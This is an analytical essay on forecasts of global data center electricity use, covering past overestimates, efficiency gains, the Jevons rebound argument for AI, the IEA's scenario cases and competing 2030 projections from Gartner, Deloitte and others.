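Forecasters have predicted enormous growth in computers' electricity use before. In a 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. Politicians and investors repeated these figures during the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001.

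Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high. One reason was that Huber and Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what most did.

Data center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide, according to Koomey and Masanet. Operators responded by making their equipment more efficient, and growth slowed. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, although the amount of computing increased by 550%.

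These numbers imply that computing grew by about 26% a year while the electricity needed per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, so total electricity use barely changed. Forecasters who assumed that the energy used per unit of internet traffic or computing would stay nearly constant got much higher totals.

High forecasts can also remain in use after the evidence no longer supports them. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeats an estimate that data centers could use almost 1,050 TWh in 2026. That figure is the top of the IEA's January 2024 range, which included cryptocurrency, and is nearly twice what Gartner now expects for the year.

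But forecasts of slow growth have also been wrong. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. It later estimated that they used about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The lab had modeled the existing industry well, but almost nobody was buying large numbers of AI servers at the time.

### Why AI may be different

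Much of the saving between 2010 and 2018 came from changes that companies can make only once. Many servers had been running nearly idle, and virtualization software let one machine do the work of several. Companies also moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centers, where cooling and other overheads are much lower. The best of those sites now have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, so cutting overheads further could save at most about a sixth of their electricity.

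Chip efficiency is not improving faster than it did from 2010 to 2018. Computing efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, according to Koomey and Masanet. The IEA's figure for AI chips, 30% to 40% a year, means doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years. But demand is growing much faster. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing by about 150% a year, while the amount of computing in data centers grew by 26% a year from 2010 to 2018. These measures are not the same, but efficiency would have to improve several times as fast as it did in that period to keep electricity use flat.

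Software could improve faster than chips. The IEA cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. Combined with better chips, this would cut the electricity needed for a given result by almost three quarters each year. Koomey and Masanet also argue that companies gave efficiency little attention early in the AI boom because they were buying whatever hardware they could get, and that shortages are now changing this. They see a resemblance to the early 2000s but don't claim to know how much efficiency will offset growth this time.

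The earlier failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts based on traffic, users or queries, but a weaker reason to distrust the IEA's projection, which is based on counting servers.

### Does efficiency raise total use?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many more uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound. If the rebound is larger than the original saving, total use rises, an outcome called the Jevons paradox.

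The argument starts from a simple formula:

**electricity use = number of tasks × electricity per task**

If the electricity per task halves, total use falls unless the number of tasks at least doubles. Whether it doubles depends on how much cheaper the tasks become and how strongly customers respond.

People who apply the argument to AI often don't work out how much saving electricity would lower the price. Electricity is only about 5% of the yearly cost of an AI data center. Suppose that every 1% fall in price raises the use of AI by about 1.5%, which is a strong response. A cooling system or chip that halved the electricity used per task but changed no other cost would cut the price of a task by about 2.5%. Customers would run about 4% more tasks, and total electricity use would still fall by 48%.

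An algorithm that halves the computing needed for each task saves chips as well as electricity, so the price of each task would fall by about half. Customers would then run 2.8 times as many tasks, and electricity use would rise by about 40%. The Jevons paradox is therefore plausible for better software and for chips that do more work per dollar, but not for savings in electricity alone.

The evidence that AI's falling cost has raised total electricity use is mostly correlational. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of AI output at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. AI use grew enormously over roughly the same period. The IEA says that lower costs are "fuelling broader adoption of AI services", and it expects AI's total electricity use to rise in the near term despite rapid gains in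 efficiency.

Koomey and Masanet disagree, and think use is growing because a new technology is spreading, not because it has become more efficient. Their objection is hard to dismiss, since AI models also became much more capable as prices fell, and people would have wanted better models even at the old prices. According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of American AI users have free chatbots. Lower prices cannot have attracted people who never paid, though lower costs probably helped companies keep the service free.

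The rebound argument is stronger for training and agents. Koomey and Masanet themselves report that AI researchers often used efficiency gains to train even bigger models, which increased electricity use. Businesses that run agents usually pay for each unit of text, so the price directly affects how many tasks they give the agents. An agent that reasons through a long task can use a thousand times as much electricity as simple text generation. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, which the IEA gives as the minimum for recent years, it would take three years for that task to use as little electricity as simple text generation does now.

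The period from 2010 to 2018 is a useful check on the claim that efficiency always raises total electricity use. Computing became far cheaper, yet data centers' electricity use rose by just 6%. Even if lower costs had caused all the growth in computing, the rebound would have only slightly exceeded the savings from efficiency. Some of that growth would surely have happened anyway, as more people got smartphones and watched video online, so the rebound was probably smaller than the savings.

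A better test would measure how use changes when a company cuts a model's price without changing the model. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which sends customers' requests to many companies' models, record both prices and use. The IEA already uses OpenRouter's data to track growth in AI use. If halving a model's price regularly more than doubled its use, and the extra use did not simply come from rival models, the rebound argument would have much firmer support.

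But a large rebound would not necessarily raise electricity use before 2028. As long as memory supply limits how many AI servers companies can buy, efficiency gains will mostly let each server do more tasks.

### The IEA's alternative cases

The IEA accounts for these uncertainties with three cases besides its Base Case. It published them in April 2025 and updated them a year later.

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035, April 2025 version | April 2026 version |
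|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and supply problems ease | Over 1,700 TWh | 1,008 TWh in 2030 and 1,637 TWh in 2035 |
| Base | The IEA's central view of AI, investment and supply | About 1,200 TWh | 945 TWh in 2030 and 1,193 TWh in 2035 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for digital services as the Base Case, met with less electricity | About 970 TWh | Largely unchanged |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weak returns and local obstacles | About 700 TWh | Largely unchanged |

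In the Headwinds Case of the original IEA study, data centers use less than 2% of the world's electricity in 2035. Their electricity use levels off because the stock of computing equipment stops growing after 2030 and becomes more efficient. Demand for digital services continues to rise, much as it did in the 2010s.

In the High Efficiency Case, data centers use a little under a fifth less electricity in 2035 than in the Base Case. The case assumes that companies use models no larger than a task needs, improve those models further and possibly move some computing onto phones and other devices. It also keeps customer demand the same as in the Base Case, so it leaves out any rebound. If cheaper AI attracted more customers, some of the saving would disappear.

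In 2026 the IEA also had the High Efficiency and Headwinds cases diverge from the Base Case somewhat later, because investment was already strong and companies were adopting AI agents. It made a larger change to the Lift-Off Case, cutting the 2030 figure from about 1,250 TWh to 1,008 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in*, whose writer reviewed the 2025 study, calls this cut the only significant revision.

The IEA's range for 2030 now looks too narrow at the upper end. The Lift-Off Case is only 63 TWh above the Base Case, and an increase of about three percentage points in average utilization would add that much demand without any additional servers. The November projection of about 1,000 TWh is almost as high as the Lift-Off Case, so the Lift-Off Case leaves almost no room for an outcome above the projection. Gartner's latest forecast is about 19% above the Lift-Off Case but within the range the IEA gave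 in 2025.

The agency has good reason to lower the Lift-Off Case, because memory and grid connections do limit growth through 2027. But those limits are less certain from 2028 to 2030, and they do not apply to how hard operators run their servers. Koomey and Masanet recommend including scenarios that differ widely from the usual view. A case with more memory factories and higher server utilization would follow that recommendation better than the present Lift-Off Case.

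### Other forecasts for 2030

Few organizations publish a worldwide forecast for 2030 in terawatt-hours. Gartner does, and the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte predicted in November 2024 that data centers would use 1,065 TWh in 2030. The consultancy McKinsey published a forecast of capacity in October 2024.

| Forecast | Date | Figure for 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Stated Policies Scenario | November 2026 | About 1,000 TWh | All data centers |
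| Gartner | June 2026 | Over 1,200 TWh and 290 GW | All data centers |
| Gartner | November 2025 | 980 TWh | All data centers |
| Deloitte | November 2024 | 1,065 TWh | All data centers |
| McKinsey | October 2024 | 171 to 219 GW | Capacity of all data centers, or about 720 to 920 TWh at 48% utilization |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | 100 GW | American AI data centers only, or about 420 TWh at 48% utilization |

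Most of the worldwide forecasts are within about 20% of 1,000 TWh, but their agreement is weaker support for the IEA's projection than it seems, because forecasters read each other's work and buy data from the same few firms. Deloitte's forecast also started from 536 TWh in 2025, about 10% above the IEA's later estimate, so it assumed slower growth than the IEA does.

BloombergNEF's much higher projection of 2,354 TWh is for 2035. If use grew at a constant rate from the IEA's 485 TWh to that level, it would reach about 1,070 TWh in 2030. The two organizations may therefore disagree mostly about the years after 2030, when the IEA expects growth to fall below 5% a year.

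### What would settle the disagreement

Whether the projection is too low or too high probably depends most on how many AI servers companies can buy from 2028 on. The IEA expects shipments of about 20 GW a year by 2030, while Gartner's forecast would require around 31 GW of additional servers a year from 2028. Memory makers' construction plans should show in 2027 which is more realistic, because a new factory takes about two years to start operating. Quarterly chip sales will later show whether the factories' output found buyers, as long as analysts convert those sales into power and not just computing capacity.

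It is harder for outsiders to tell whether AI earns enough to pay for all this equipment. Revenue figures help, but they arrive late and mix AI with other services. The rental price of older chips could be a better early sign. If customers still pay high rents for a three-year-old chip, computing is scarce and construction will probably continue. If rents fell sharply without a new generation of chips to explain it, that would mean companies had bought too much equipment.

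Forecasters nearly agree on utilization, but they could all be wrong. Gartner's figures for 2030 imply 47%, close to the IEA's 48%. If AI agents working through the night raised utilization at AI-focused sites from 48% to 60%, those sites would use about 116 TWh more in 2030 than the 465 TWh projected in April. Meter readings from individual sites would show the actual utilization. The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but most of the world's capacity is outside the EU.

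For conventional data centers, the useful numbers are shipments of servers without AI chips and the share of AI servers that go to ordinary businesses. If both stay low through 2027, the IEA will have overestimated this part of the 2030 total by roughly 100 TWh. That could cancel out an underestimate for AI and leave the total almost exactly right.

The growth figure for 2026 will be an early test of the projection, which requires growth of about 16% a year. Gartner expects 26% in 2026. Electricity use could grow that much and still match the projection of 1,000 TWh in 2030 if it then grew by 13% a year. But if it grew by another 24% in 2027, as Gartner forecasts, it would reach about 760 TWh by the IEA's count, and growth would then have to fall below 10% a year for the projection to hold.
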